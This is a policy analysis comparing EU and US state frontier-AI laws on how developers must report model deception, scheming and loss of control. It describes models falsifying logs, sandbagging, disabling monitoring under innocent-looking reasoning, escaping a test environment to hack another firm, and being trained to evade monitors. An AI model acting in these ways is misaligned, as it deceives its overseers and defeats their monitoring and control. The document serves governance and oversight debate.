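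- **Catastrophic harm.** A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- **Loss of control.** A developer or user loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury. One injury is enough.
- **Deception of the developer.** A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, subject to two limits.

The Act doesn't define loss of control, which makes the report harder to compare with one under the Code. Suppose an agent ignores an instruction to stop and a patient is injured as a result. It's debatable whether the developer lost control or the software malfunctioned, and the developer makes the first judgment. If the same agent destroys a company's records but injures nobody, the loss-of-control category doesn't apply.

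Under SB 53, a model copying its own weights to an outside server would count as a weights incident only if someone was hurt. Under the Code, the developer would have five days to report it as a serious cybersecurity breach. California lawmakers had considered a broader rule but narrowed certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to the Assembly committee's analysis.

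Deception of the developer is the only category that requires no harm, and the only place where the Act deals directly with scheming. The category doesn't depend on the model's ultimate goals, so a developer need not prove that the model was seeking power. The deception must be aimed at the developer's controls or monitoring, which excludes a model that lies to a customer about a refund. A model that openly refuses to be shut down is also excluded, because the refusal isn't deceptive.

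### The limits on reporting deception

The deception must occur "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This limit makes sense because researchers try to provoke models into deceiving them, and companies would have a reason to run fewer or gentler tests if they had to report every success to the state.

The limit excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the behaviour in question. If a developer tests a model's hacking skill and the model falsifies a log to hide its actions from the monitor, the episode could still qualify, because the test was not designed to elicit deception. The same applies if a model learns during training to conceal its shortcuts. Sandbagging may be the clearest case, since a test of biological knowledge is not designed to make a model feign ignorance.

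Decoys are harder to classify. A developer might plant a fake password in its ordinary internal systems to see whether a model steals it and covers its tracks. Because the test is designed to elicit this conduct, the developer could fairly argue that it needn't report what happens. This is awkward because good tests for scheming should look like real use. As a developer gets better at building them, more of its evidence will come from episodes that it can keep out of an incident report. The developer may have to summarise the results in a transparency report, but only if the test was part of an assessment of catastrophic risk under its framework.

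The second, stricter limit is that the model must deceive the developer "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", so the threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion applies again. A coding agent that falsely claims to have run its tests, and edits a log to support the claim, has deceived its developer and interfered with monitoring, but the developer could reasonably decide that the episode demonstrates no increased risk of mass casualties. Without a filter like this, Cal OES might receive a great many reports of petty dishonesty by coding agents.

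The Act doesn't explain what "materially increased" means or what the developer should compare the risk with. If a developer raises its estimate of the yearly chance of a catastrophe from one of its models from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000 after discovering deception, it could justify reporting because the risk has tripled, or not reporting because the risk has grown by only 2 in 100,000. If the developer had already assumed that its model might deceive it, the discovery might not raise its estimate at all, so a company with a pessimistic published assessment could have less to report than one with an optimistic assessment.

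This limit also hinders early warning. Deception is easiest to deal with while the model is too weak to do serious damage, but that is also when a developer can most easily conclude that the risk has not materially increased. The wording may also delay reports, because the 15 days run from discovery of the "critical safety incident", and a developer could argue that it hasn't discovered one until it has finished assessing the risk.

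The report can be brief. It has to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use. The developer may amend it later but doesn't have to. Members of the public can also submit reports, although few of them will be able to see a model deceiving its developer. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that the state laws don't specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence the developer must keep. A developer could therefore report that a model had deceived it without examining whether the model's training caused the deception.

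### The two regimes side by side

| | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Minimise the risk of deception during tests; report all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk | No express duty to test; report deception that subverts the developer's controls, within two limits |
| Loss of control | Assess for every model with systemic risk | Assess under the developer's own framework, where mass harm could follow; report as an incident if someone dies or is injured |
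| Training method | Describe at a high level, with differences from earlier models and plans for six months | No duty unless the framework covers it |
| Internal models | Run lighter tests during development; disclose plans to use a model to develop others | Cover internal use in the framework; send summaries of assessments; report incidents |
| Recipient | AI Office; the public gets summaries where necessary | The public gets the framework and release report; Cal OES gets incident reports and internal-use summaries |
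| Deadline at release | Model Report by release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim version | Transparency report by release |
| Later deadlines | Updates at least every six months for the most capable models; incident reports in two to 15 days | Framework changes within 30 days; internal-use summaries every three months by default; incident reports in 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger |

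CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares nine frontier AI frameworks, including the EU Code of Practice and SB 53, and finds that four elements recur: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. It also concludes that the EU's rules cover more models and address more risks and harms than any current state law. The table supports both findings, but the two frameworks agree mostly on which documents a developer produces. A company could send the AI Office much information about deception and training that California would not require.

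SB 53 goes further than the Code in two ways. It requires developers to report regularly on risk from internal use, whereas the Code's main report is due when the model goes on the market. It also sets a deadline for reporting deception that is dangerous but causes no harm, which the Code usually classes as a near miss.

### One training mistake under both regimes

Suppose that a large developer has signed the Code and that SB 53 covers its latest model. The developer states in the model's system card that, to guard against deception, it does not base rewards on the chain of thought. Two months after release, an engineer discovers that on one group of coding tasks, the grader read the model's reasoning as well as its answers and gave higher rewards when the reasoning looked tidy. Nobody has seen the model misbehave, but the developer can no longer be sure that the model's reasoning accurately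 reflects what it is doing.

In Europe, the developer has already submitted its Model Report. Whether it must update the report depends on why it said the model was safe to release. If it relied on having read the model's reasoning and found no deception, the mistake undermines that justification. The developer must then update the report and send it to the AI Office within five business days of approving the new version internally. It should correct its description of the training method at the same time. Because the five days start when the developer approves the update, not when the engineer discovers the mistake, the developer has some control over when the AI Office finds out.

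If the developer relied instead on evidence that the model could not evade oversight, it could argue that its justification still stands. The next occasion to disclose the error would then be the six-monthly update, assuming the model is among the developer's most capable and no exemption applies. A high-level description of training in that update might leave out the error, although the omission would be hard to defend if the original report had specifically stated that the reward excluded the reasoning. There is no serious incident to report, because nothing has gone wrong outside the training run. The public summary does not have to mention training.

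California's incident rules don't apply either, because the developer made the mistake and the model is not known to have deceived anyone. The transparency report was due at release, and the Act does not expressly require the developer to correct it afterwards. If the developer retrains the model to repair the damage, it may have to publish a new report, but only if the new version is "substantially modified". The developer's own framework sets out how it decides that.

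The sentence in the system card is a bigger problem. The developer wrote it in good faith, so the original statement is probably exempt from the ban on false statements, but repeating it after the engineer's discovery would not be exempt. The Act doesn't specify whether leaving the old text online counts as repeating it, so a cautious company would correct the text.

If the developer's framework contains the same promise about reward, the developer has broken the law by failing to comply with it, even though the error was accidental. The Act contains no express duty to report such a breach. It would protect an engineer who reported the breach if the engineer was a covered employee, and the general whistleblower law would protect other engineers. If the framework makes no promise about reward, there is no breach to report, and a covered employee would have to argue that the error created a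 specific and substantial danger to get the Act's protection.

Cal OES might still learn of the mistake through the internal-use summaries. If the company's own staff use the model and the company reassesses the risk in light of the error, it must summarise that assessment in its next submission. But if it doesn't reassess the risk and its framework doesn't address such errors, it could correct one sentence on its website without reporting anything more to the state.

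Suppose that three weeks later the same model, while in use inside the company, switches off part of a logging system while its chain of thought describes routine maintenance. This looks like deception that subverts monitoring, and it happened outside any test. If the developer concludes that the event demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, it has 15 days to tell Cal OES. The developer must explain why the event qualifies and state that it involved internal use, but it does not have to mention the reward error that may have taught the model to write reassuring reasoning.

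The AI Office would not receive an incident report, since there was no harm. It would probably receive an updated Model Report, because a release decision that relied on the chain of thought would now be very hard to justify. That update should explain more about the cause than the report to Cal OES would, but it might well arrive later.

### How far New York and Illinois copy the law

Amendments to New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) replaced much of the bill's text with California's but kept several of its original provisions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) shows that the act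 includes the deception incident from California's law, with both of its limits. The required contents of an incident report also match California's in the text reproduced by IRMI.

The main difference in reporting is that New York requires developers to disclose incidents within 72 hours, while California gives them 15 days (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). New York's law also lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules. That office might be able to clarify phrases that California has left vague, such as "materially increased". New York has no whistleblower provisions of its own.

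Illinois followed with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Its definition of catastrophic risk is virtually identical to California's and New York's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill lists the same four kinds of incident in nearly the same words. The reporting deadlines match New York's, at 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework duties start a year later.

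SB 53 already requires an anonymous internal channel for whistleblowers, monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors, though Davis Wright Tremaine also cites these three measures as ways Illinois goes beyond California. Illinois's actual addition is an annual independent audit of large developers, starting in 2028. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped in negotiations heavily influenced by industry. California's lawmakers had also removed an audit requirement, which would have started in 2030.

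Dunne (2026) thinks the three laws look intentionally coordinated, with shared scope, definitions and core obligations. They are close enough that a developer could write one framework for all of them. But their similarity is weak evidence that they are changing what developers do. CSIS observes that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency as the right starting point, arguing that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

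All three states also let developers meet certain duties by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains. In California this applies only to incident reporting, and Cal OES must first designate the federal standard. Illinois accepts a federal standard only if it requires audits at least as rigorous as the state's own.

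The Illinois audits could give an outsider a closer look at the training run than SB 53 does. An auditor has to check whether a developer has followed its own framework. If the developer promised in that framework to keep reward off the chain of thought, the check should involve examining the reward code or records of what it did. In the hypothetical case above, such an auditor might have found the engineer's error independently, but would have had no reason to look for it if the developer had made no promise about reward.

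## Three views of what mandated disclosure does to safety practice

Illinois's auditors will check whether developers keep their promises, but not whether those promises are adequate. How serious this weakness is depends on what one expects disclosure to achieve. Supporters of California's approach expect standards to rise as companies make public commitments and lawmakers learn from what they publish. Critics who want stricter laws expect companies to keep training models as they please until someone else sets the rules. A third view is that reporting duties can do harm by rewarding companies for whatever looks good in a report and discouraging them from looking for deception in their models.

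### The case that disclosure raises standards

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he agreed with its author, state senator Scott Wiener, that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he wanted an approach "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", according to an Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53. He convened experts led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), set out the "trust but verify" principle behind SB 53.

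The argument starts with the safety commitments that developers made before any law required them, which they could drop without legal consequences. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of such commitments into accountability that others can evaluate, monitor and enforce. A company that has promised not to apply reward to a model's chain of thought must now keep that promise, or publish the change and justify it.

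Publication also lets outsiders compare companies, which have developed their models largely out of public view, as an article in Lawfare points out. If four developers describe how they audit for hidden aims and a fifth doesn't mention it, journalists, customers and job applicants can ask the fifth why. These comparisons don't require anyone to know in advance which audit works best, and a developer whose framework lacks detail can copy from a better one.

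The last step is using disclosure to inform later laws. Singer and colleagues, in the Carnegie report of November 2026, describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench ineffective policies, while those that wait may leave society exposed to serious risks. Disclosure is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence in the meantime. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, had already called SB 53 a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures". Disclosure suits scheming quite well because researchers still disagree about which training practices prevent it. If several developers used different practices and reported how often their models deceived them, lawmakers might eventually learn which practice to require. But the reports would have to give both the method and the result in comparable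 form, and SB 53 requires neither.

Critics object that a company can comply by promising very little. The best reply is that disclosure was always meant as a first step. Singer and colleagues write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", and they want California to build up independent evaluation and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. On this view, SB 53 should be judged by whether it leads to better rules.

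The results of SB 53's first year are mixed. California's leaders moved towards tougher rules in 2026, but the law may not have supplied much of the evidence that persuaded them. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan makes this objection in *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), her summary of a bill to strengthen the law. While OpenAI was testing its agents that summer, they hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bauer-Kahan writes that it is unclear whether this or any other incident of the past year met SB 53's reporting threshold, and that much of what the public knows comes from companies' voluntary reports. Defenders can answer that Cal OES also receives confidential summaries, so officials may know more than outsiders do.

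The people making this case have some ties to the industry. Cuéllar, who helped lead the 2025 report and contributed to the Carnegie one, has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser on the Carnegie report, now works at OpenAI. Both finished their work on the Carnegie report before they moved. Their ties don't make the argument wrong, but they are relevant because it favors trusting companies with a good deal of discretion.

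### The case that disclosure is too weak to reach training

In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) accepts that the law is a good first step but argues that it has no systematic way to verify compliance, no standard that a company's commitments must meet, and no mechanism for responding to an emergency. A company could write, in effect, that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks" because it considers them unimportant, and still comply. SB 53 also would not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it found in a model already in use.

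This last point is slightly overstated, because a large developer must carry out any mitigation its framework promises. ARI answers that a company can quickly drop a commitment by publishing an updated policy. SB 53 requires a justification for a material change but sets no standard for judging it.

ARI also uses the first view's founding document to argue against SB 53. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* stated that "transparency alone is insufficient", cited the tobacco industry's distortion of public understanding, and called independent verification necessary. So the two camps agree that someone should check what companies report, but disagree about whether companies should write the standard that the checkers apply.

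Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* scores SB 53 against ten principles on a four-level scale. The law scores no higher than "partial" on any principle and is rated "absent" on explainability, partly because it doesn't require audits of the chain of thought. The analysis concludes that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions". The scores are weak evidence because the scale rewards demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance, so a disclosure law was bound to score badly. However, the lack of chain-of-thought audits would matter for scheming regardless of the scale used.

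This view also needs a reason why companies wouldn't improve once the public could compare them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, gave one in December 2026 when he said that basic safety practices exist but "companies largely are not doing them", because none will risk falling behind (quoted in White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, 2026). If he is right, comparison puts little pressure on companies, because if all five leading developers skip an expensive audit, none of their reports will look unusual.

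Supporters of disclosure can reply that lawmakers don't yet know what duties to write. That is a good argument against a statutory rule on rewards, but a weaker one against requiring outside testing or a way to contain a dangerous model, because both would be useful whichever theory of scheming is correct.

### SB 1047, the rejected alternative

Wiener's earlier bill sought to impose binding duties. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), opens with a statement by current and former employees of frontier AI companies, who listed human extinction through loss of control among the possible risks. Such warnings from insiders are a reason for the state to require safeguards rather than leave them to the companies' discretion.

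Both houses passed SB 1047 at the end of August 2024 (*Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024). The bill required audits, a shutdown capability and safety procedures before training, all of which SB 53 later left out. The law firm ZwillGen also lists a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and large penalties tied to computing, and Stanford Law School adds prohibitions on deployment and a dedicated regulatory board.

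The shutdown duty drew some of the sharpest criticism. Opponents called it technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers but not copies that other people have downloaded. The objection is therefore strong for models with downloadable weights and much weaker for those available only through the developer's own service.

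Wiener came back in 2025 with SB 53. According to a hearing transcript published by CalMatters, he reminded the committee that Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 and that the veto message had set up the working group. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that the new bill was also weaker by the time it became law, after lobbying by the technology industry. For people who favour duties, this history shows that California chose disclosure because it could pass.

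Newsom has since moved a long way towards their position. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, he asked for advice on four changes:

- placing independent verifiers inside large developers' laboratories
- having verifiers check the frameworks, reports and risk assessments that companies file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular checks that it works
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover more losses of control

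LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed. The recommendations followed in November. According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release from his office, "the state, not companies themselves, should set baseline standards", and the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

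Both camps can cite Newsom's change of mind as support. He had asked for evidence in 2024 and acted after incidents provided it, which is roughly how the first view says policy should work. His critics can point out that the state had to start building in late 2026 what SB 1047 would have begun two years earlier. The order gives the state until May 2027 just to publish the application criteria for verification organisations.

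### What AB 1 and SB 27 would require

California legislators introduced two bills on 7 December 2026 that would turn much of this into law. The bills are only proposals, and the session does not begin in earnest until January 2027.

Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 would amend SB 53. AB 1 is closer to SB 1047 than SB 53 is. The Assembly's privacy committee heard SB 1047 in June 2024, when Bauer-Kahan was chair.

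| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force) | AB 1 (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Annual third-party audits | None required | Evaluators whom the state assigns to work inside large developers |
| Before training or use | Safety procedures before training | Whatever review the developer's framework describes | Assessment of catastrophic risk before internal use and before release |
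| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 24 hours, or one hour for imminent danger to life |
| Emergencies | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No power to intervene | Cal OES can issue emergency orders |

AB 1 would also widen the incident definition to cover the losses of control of summer 2026 and strengthen whistleblower protections. It would define a large developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. SB 53 uses revenue instead, so a company with costly research and few customers can avoid its heavier duties. In *RTFB*, a commentary on both bills, Mowshowitz (2026) adds that AB 1 would lower the model threshold to the EU's figure of 10^25 operations and treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, as a catastrophic risk.

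SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would go further by requiring the largest developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power between reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers. Independent evaluators would verify the figures. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill would also cap the share of computing power used for self-improvement and make companies wait before using a new model to train others. Cal OES would review both limits every quarter. The agency could also require a minimum share for risk mitigation, but only with regulatory findings and a review of less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* (2026). State senator Josh Becker, who wrote the bill, expects it to cover the five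 fastest-moving laboratories, which he did not name.

As their sponsors describe them, neither bill would specify what a developer should reward in training. AB 1 might still affect training if evaluators working inside a company could read its records of what was rewarded. SB 27 would control when a model may take part in training its successor, but not how.

The best objection to both is the Carnegie report's point that early rules may entrench the wrong policies. Mowshowitz takes it seriously, writing that he would not have endorsed a bill like SB 27 a year earlier, for fear that the state would implement it badly or too aggressively. He endorses it now because he thinks self-improvement could be less than a year away, so his answer to the objection depends on that forecast.

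### The case that mandates misdirect effort

Some of the arguments in the third case come from people who favour some form of regulation, and some count against strict duties as much as against disclosure.

The simplest complaint is that disclosure takes time away from research, because the people who ran the tests are usually the best able to explain how a model deceived them. A developer that operates in Europe and California already writes for two regulators, and New York and Illinois will soon add two more. One reply is that the American laws share much of their text, and that a system card can also serve as California's transparency report. A company with revenue above $500 million can also hire more staff, though it may find few who understand scheming.

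Some people think big companies welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Mowshowitz expects critics of the new bills to make this charge of "regulatory capture". He answers that the bills' meaningful restrictions apply only to frontier laboratories, which would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage.

Another worry is that mandates lock in immature measures. Suppose a developer's framework commits it to a particular test for sandbagging, and a year later its models can recognise the test. The developer has to keep running the test until it revises the framework, and if most of its competitors use the same test, Europe's "best practice" standard gives it some reason to keep it. This problem seems fairly small under SB 53, because a developer can revise its framework if it publishes an explanation. It would be larger if lawmakers wrote the test into a statute. ARI,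 on the opposite side of the debate, shares this concern and wants an agency to be able to update any federal law.

Companies also treat published measures as targets. According to Mowshowitz, the commentator known as Roon thinks AB 1 seems good but has mixed feelings about SB 27 because it caps fractions of computing power. One reason for concern is that a company could meet such a cap without reducing the work it limits. Suppose a company uses 40 units of computing power for self-improvement and 60 for everything else, and the state caps self-improvement at 25% of the total. The company could cut self-improvement to 20 units, or it could leave it at 40 and expand its other work to 120. Verified reports would show full compliance in both cases. This isn't fatal to the bill, because Cal OES could tighten the cap at its next quarterly review if someone there noticed the problem.

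The same problem is worse for scheming. If regulators and journalists compared developers by how often a standard monitor catches their models deceiving, the easiest way to improve the score would be to train against that monitor. One developer might report deception in 2% of runs without doing this, while another trained its model until the monitor caught deception in only 0.2%. The second would look ten times safer even if its model deceived just as often.

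The best reply is to require developers to disclose the method along with the score. A reader who knew that the second developer had trained against the monitor would discount its 0.2%. The Code partly does this by requiring signatories to explain how they ran their tests and to describe the limitations of their mitigations. SB 53 has no such requirement, so this criticism is stronger in California than in Europe.

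### Whether reporting duties discourage testing

A developer that must report deception may prefer not to find it. Suppose a new test costs $1 million and has a 10% chance of revealing serious deception, and that learning about the deception in time to fix it would be worth $30 million to the company. The test's expected benefit is $3 million, so it is worth running. Now suppose the company must report whatever it finds, and that the resulting publicity, delay and questions from officials would cost $25 million. Each discovery is then worth only $5 million. The expected benefit falls to $500,000, so the company saves money by skipping the test.

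If reporting a problem harmed a company more than discovering it helped, a better test would leave the company worse off because it would be more likely to find one. Developers would then have a reason to choose weak tests, even if the law required testing.

SB 53's exemption for evaluations designed to elicit deception removes much of this problem. The remaining incentive to avoid discovering incidents applies mostly to monitoring of ordinary use. A company that reads fewer of its internal agents' logs will discover fewer incidents, and SB 53 sets no minimum for how many it must read. The "materially increased" threshold weakens this incentive, since a company can often decide that a discovery doesn't meet the threshold.

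The most direct remedy is to make the search compulsory. The Code already requires state-of-the-art evaluations, and AB 1 would require a risk assessment before internal use. But AB 1 would also increase the burden that follows a discovery, because it defines incidents more broadly and sets a 24-hour deadline. Its effect would therefore depend largely on its embedded evaluators. A company would no longer benefit from ignorance if the evaluators had access to the same information as its monitors. But if the company could choose what to show them, the bill could strengthen its incentive to remain ignorant instead of overcoming it.

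The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Companies volunteered information about losses of control when it was unclear that SB 53 required it, which suggests that they fear disclosure less than the argument requires. But in November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and other developers may conclude that disclosing incidents is legally risky. Yet the suit also gives them a reason to watch their models more closely, because Bonta alleges that OpenAI did not adequately secure and monitor its models during testing.

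### The facts that divide the three views

The case for mandated disclosure depends heavily on which developers the rules cover. Disclosure can raise standards only if it binds the developers who lag behind, and a voluntary code may attract mostly companies that already meet its requirements. Complaints about cost are much weaker if the heaviest duties fall on about five rich companies.

The three views also lead to different predictions about the reports. If disclosure raises standards, reports on deception should become more comparable and more detailed. If companies treat each promise as a liability, the wording should become vaguer, perhaps in much the same way across companies. If mandates reward scores that look good, developers should settle on the same measures, preferably ones on which they score well. Reports could therefore grow more alike under any of the three views, so evidence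 that they have is of little use without examining what they have in common.

Officials' ability to check the reports matters to all three views. A "trust but verify" approach requires someone who can verify, and ARI thinks SB 53 leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Checking would also give developers less to gain from reporting a misleading score or using a lenient test.

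It is still unclear whether developers train and test differently because of the rules. The first view would gain support if a developer stopped applying reward to the chain of thought after the duties began and could show that the duties were the reason. The second would look right if training stayed the same while the disclosure documents grew longer. The third predicts changes for the worse, such as training against a published test or monitoring internal agents less.

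## Which developers signed, endorsed or resisted, and whom the rules reach

Most leading Western developers have accepted the Code's safety and security chapter, with Meta the main exception. The leading Chinese developers have not signed. SB 53 binds companies whether or not they support it, so a company's opinion of the law mostly indicates how burdensome the company expected it to be. Coverage depends on the law's thresholds, which appear to exclude most of the models Anthropic released in 2026.

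### Who signed the Code

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, down from 28 on its April list. Eight companies no longer appeared and one was new, but none of the nine was a major developer. xAI, now SpaceXAI, had signed only the safety chapter.

The total number of signatories overstates the safety chapter's reach. The European Commission says a company may sign the chapter even if it has no model with systemic risk and doesn't intend to build one. Many of the smaller signatories are probably in that position.

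| Developer | The Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed in full | Endorsed the bill before it became law |
| OpenAI | Signed in full | Lobbied against it, supported it once signed, then asked for additions |
| Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral | Signed in full | Not prominent on either side |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Signed the safety chapter only | Not prominent on either side |
| Meta | Refused | Lobbied against it |
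| Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek | Did not sign | Not prominent on either side |

Anthropic and OpenAI announced in July 2025 that they would sign the Code. Anthropic praised it for advancing transparency, safety and accountability, and OpenAI described signing as part of its commitment to European users. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, welcomed the AI Office's direct contact with industry. Amazon signed with little public explanation.

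Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, wrote that the company would sign but worried that the AI Act and the Code could slow the development and use of AI in Europe. Mistral signed even though its chief executive had joined other European executives that same month in asking for a two-year pause on important parts of the AI Act.

The Commission advertises signing the Code as a way to reduce paperwork and gain legal certainty, which should appeal to companies that dislike the AI Act as much as to those that support it. A signature is therefore weak evidence that a company agrees with the Code, and weaker evidence that it has changed its practices.

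xAI stated that it "supports AI safety", according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, but it objected to other parts of the Code as harmful to innovation and called the copyright rules overreach. For scheming, its partial signature is about as good as a full one, because the Code's duties on deception and loss of control are all in the chapter it signed.

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reports that Meta had already announced it would not sign when the Commission published the first signatures. Meta's global affairs chief argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. The second complaint has some basis, since the Act does not require details such as five random transcripts from each evaluation. But the Code is voluntary. It also gives companies a clearer idea of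 what the regulator will accept, so the complaint about uncertainty is harder to understand.

The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* names Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek as not having signed by early 2026, and none is on the September list. The three companies have said little publicly about why.

### What refusing to sign costs

The AI Act applies to Meta, and to any Chinese developer that offers a sufficiently powerful model in the EU, as well as to the Code's signatories. Developers that have not signed must show compliance some other way. In its *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), ALLAI expects them to need gap analyses, independent evaluations and extensive documentation, and to face closer scrutiny, while signatories face fewer audits and simpler requests for information. ALLAI made these predictions a year before the AI Office could use its enforcement powers, so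 the actual treatment may differ.

A gap analysis compares a company's own measures with those in the Code. If Meta, which refused to sign the Code, chooses this route, it could still explain its tests for deception by reference to the Code. The Code may therefore influence non-signatories' documentation, although they can argue that a quite different method serves the Act equally well. Their reports would also be harder to compare with those of signatories.

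Refusing to sign the Code had few consequences in the first year. The rules on models became enforceable only on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026), so until then the AI Office couldn't fine anyone for breaking them. Signatories also had some leeway, because the Commission accepted that they might need time to put every measure in place, especially those on cybersecurity. Differences between Meta and the signatories during that year are therefore weak evidence of the Code's effect now that the AI Office can enforce the Act.

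### Positions on SB 53

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, before Newsom signed it. *OpenAI要監控訓練AI，法案補什麼* (林, 2026) reports that when Anthropic later published its framework under the law, it argued that voluntary commitments need a public minimum behind them because competition might otherwise lead companies to weaken them. Anthropic wants similar federal duties for the largest developers, without a fixed list of technical requirements. Whether or not its argument about competition is right, these views fit its commercial interests, since it already published much of what SB 53 requires and a legal minimum would mainly affect competitors that published less.

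Meta lobbied against the bill but called it a positive step after Newsom signed it. The lobby group Chamber of Progress asked Newsom for a veto. According to 林, the group feared that California's rules would conflict with those elsewhere, that the definitions of risk were too broad, and that disclosure would expose trade secrets. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and xAI took no comparably prominent position on SB 53, and the lobby group's request is not evidence of their views.

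OpenAI's position has changed the most. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) reports that the company opposed SB 1047 in 2024, arguing that the bill would chill the AI economy. In August 2025 OpenAI, which had just committed to the EU Code, wrote to Newsom proposing that California treat developers as compliant if they had signed the Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Under this proposal, a confidential report to the AI Office could have replaced a public one in California.

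OpenAI supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it, and has since backed the New York and Illinois laws, which are stricter in some respects. It calls this approach "reverse federalism", meaning that states adopt compatible protections which eventually become a national standard. By July 2026 the protections it considered suitable included published frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, but it wanted the federal government to lead the evaluation of the most advanced models.

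### OpenAI's request for monitoring during training

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53, becoming the first major developer to do so. Two of its models had broken out of a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, quotes the company's view that the law should "be amended to expand safeguards". It made two proposals:

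- Developers would have to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents while training or evaluating them.
- Developers would have to strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development, partly to stop models from getting around internal controls.

This would go beyond disclosure, because the law would require a safety practice whether or not a company had promised it. But OpenAI defined serious incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition would cover a model that broke into another company's servers, but not one that hid its reward hacking from OpenAI or deliberately gave wrong answers in a test, if its conduct did not affect outsiders.

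Monitoring during training also makes it easy for a developer to train against the monitor, and the reported proposal would not prevent this. A duty to monitor would therefore help most against scheming if developers also had to disclose whether they had trained against the monitor.

Some observers doubted OpenAI's motives. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the executive Darren Kimura thinks companies as large as OpenAI may be able to absorb the costs while competitors may not. OpenAI wrote that its new safeguards had needed substantial engineering work, used "meaningful compute" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

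The suspicion is reasonable, but it depends on which rivals would have to comply. Training a model with 10^26 operations takes about 70 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, at an average of 400 trillion operations a second. At $2 an hour that comes to about $140 million, though newer chips would be cheaper. Few companies that can pay this are small. If the duty fell only on developers above the Act's revenue threshold, it would burden rivals such as Google, Meta and Anthropic. A start-up with costly research and few customers would have more reason to complain if the duty covered every frontier developer.

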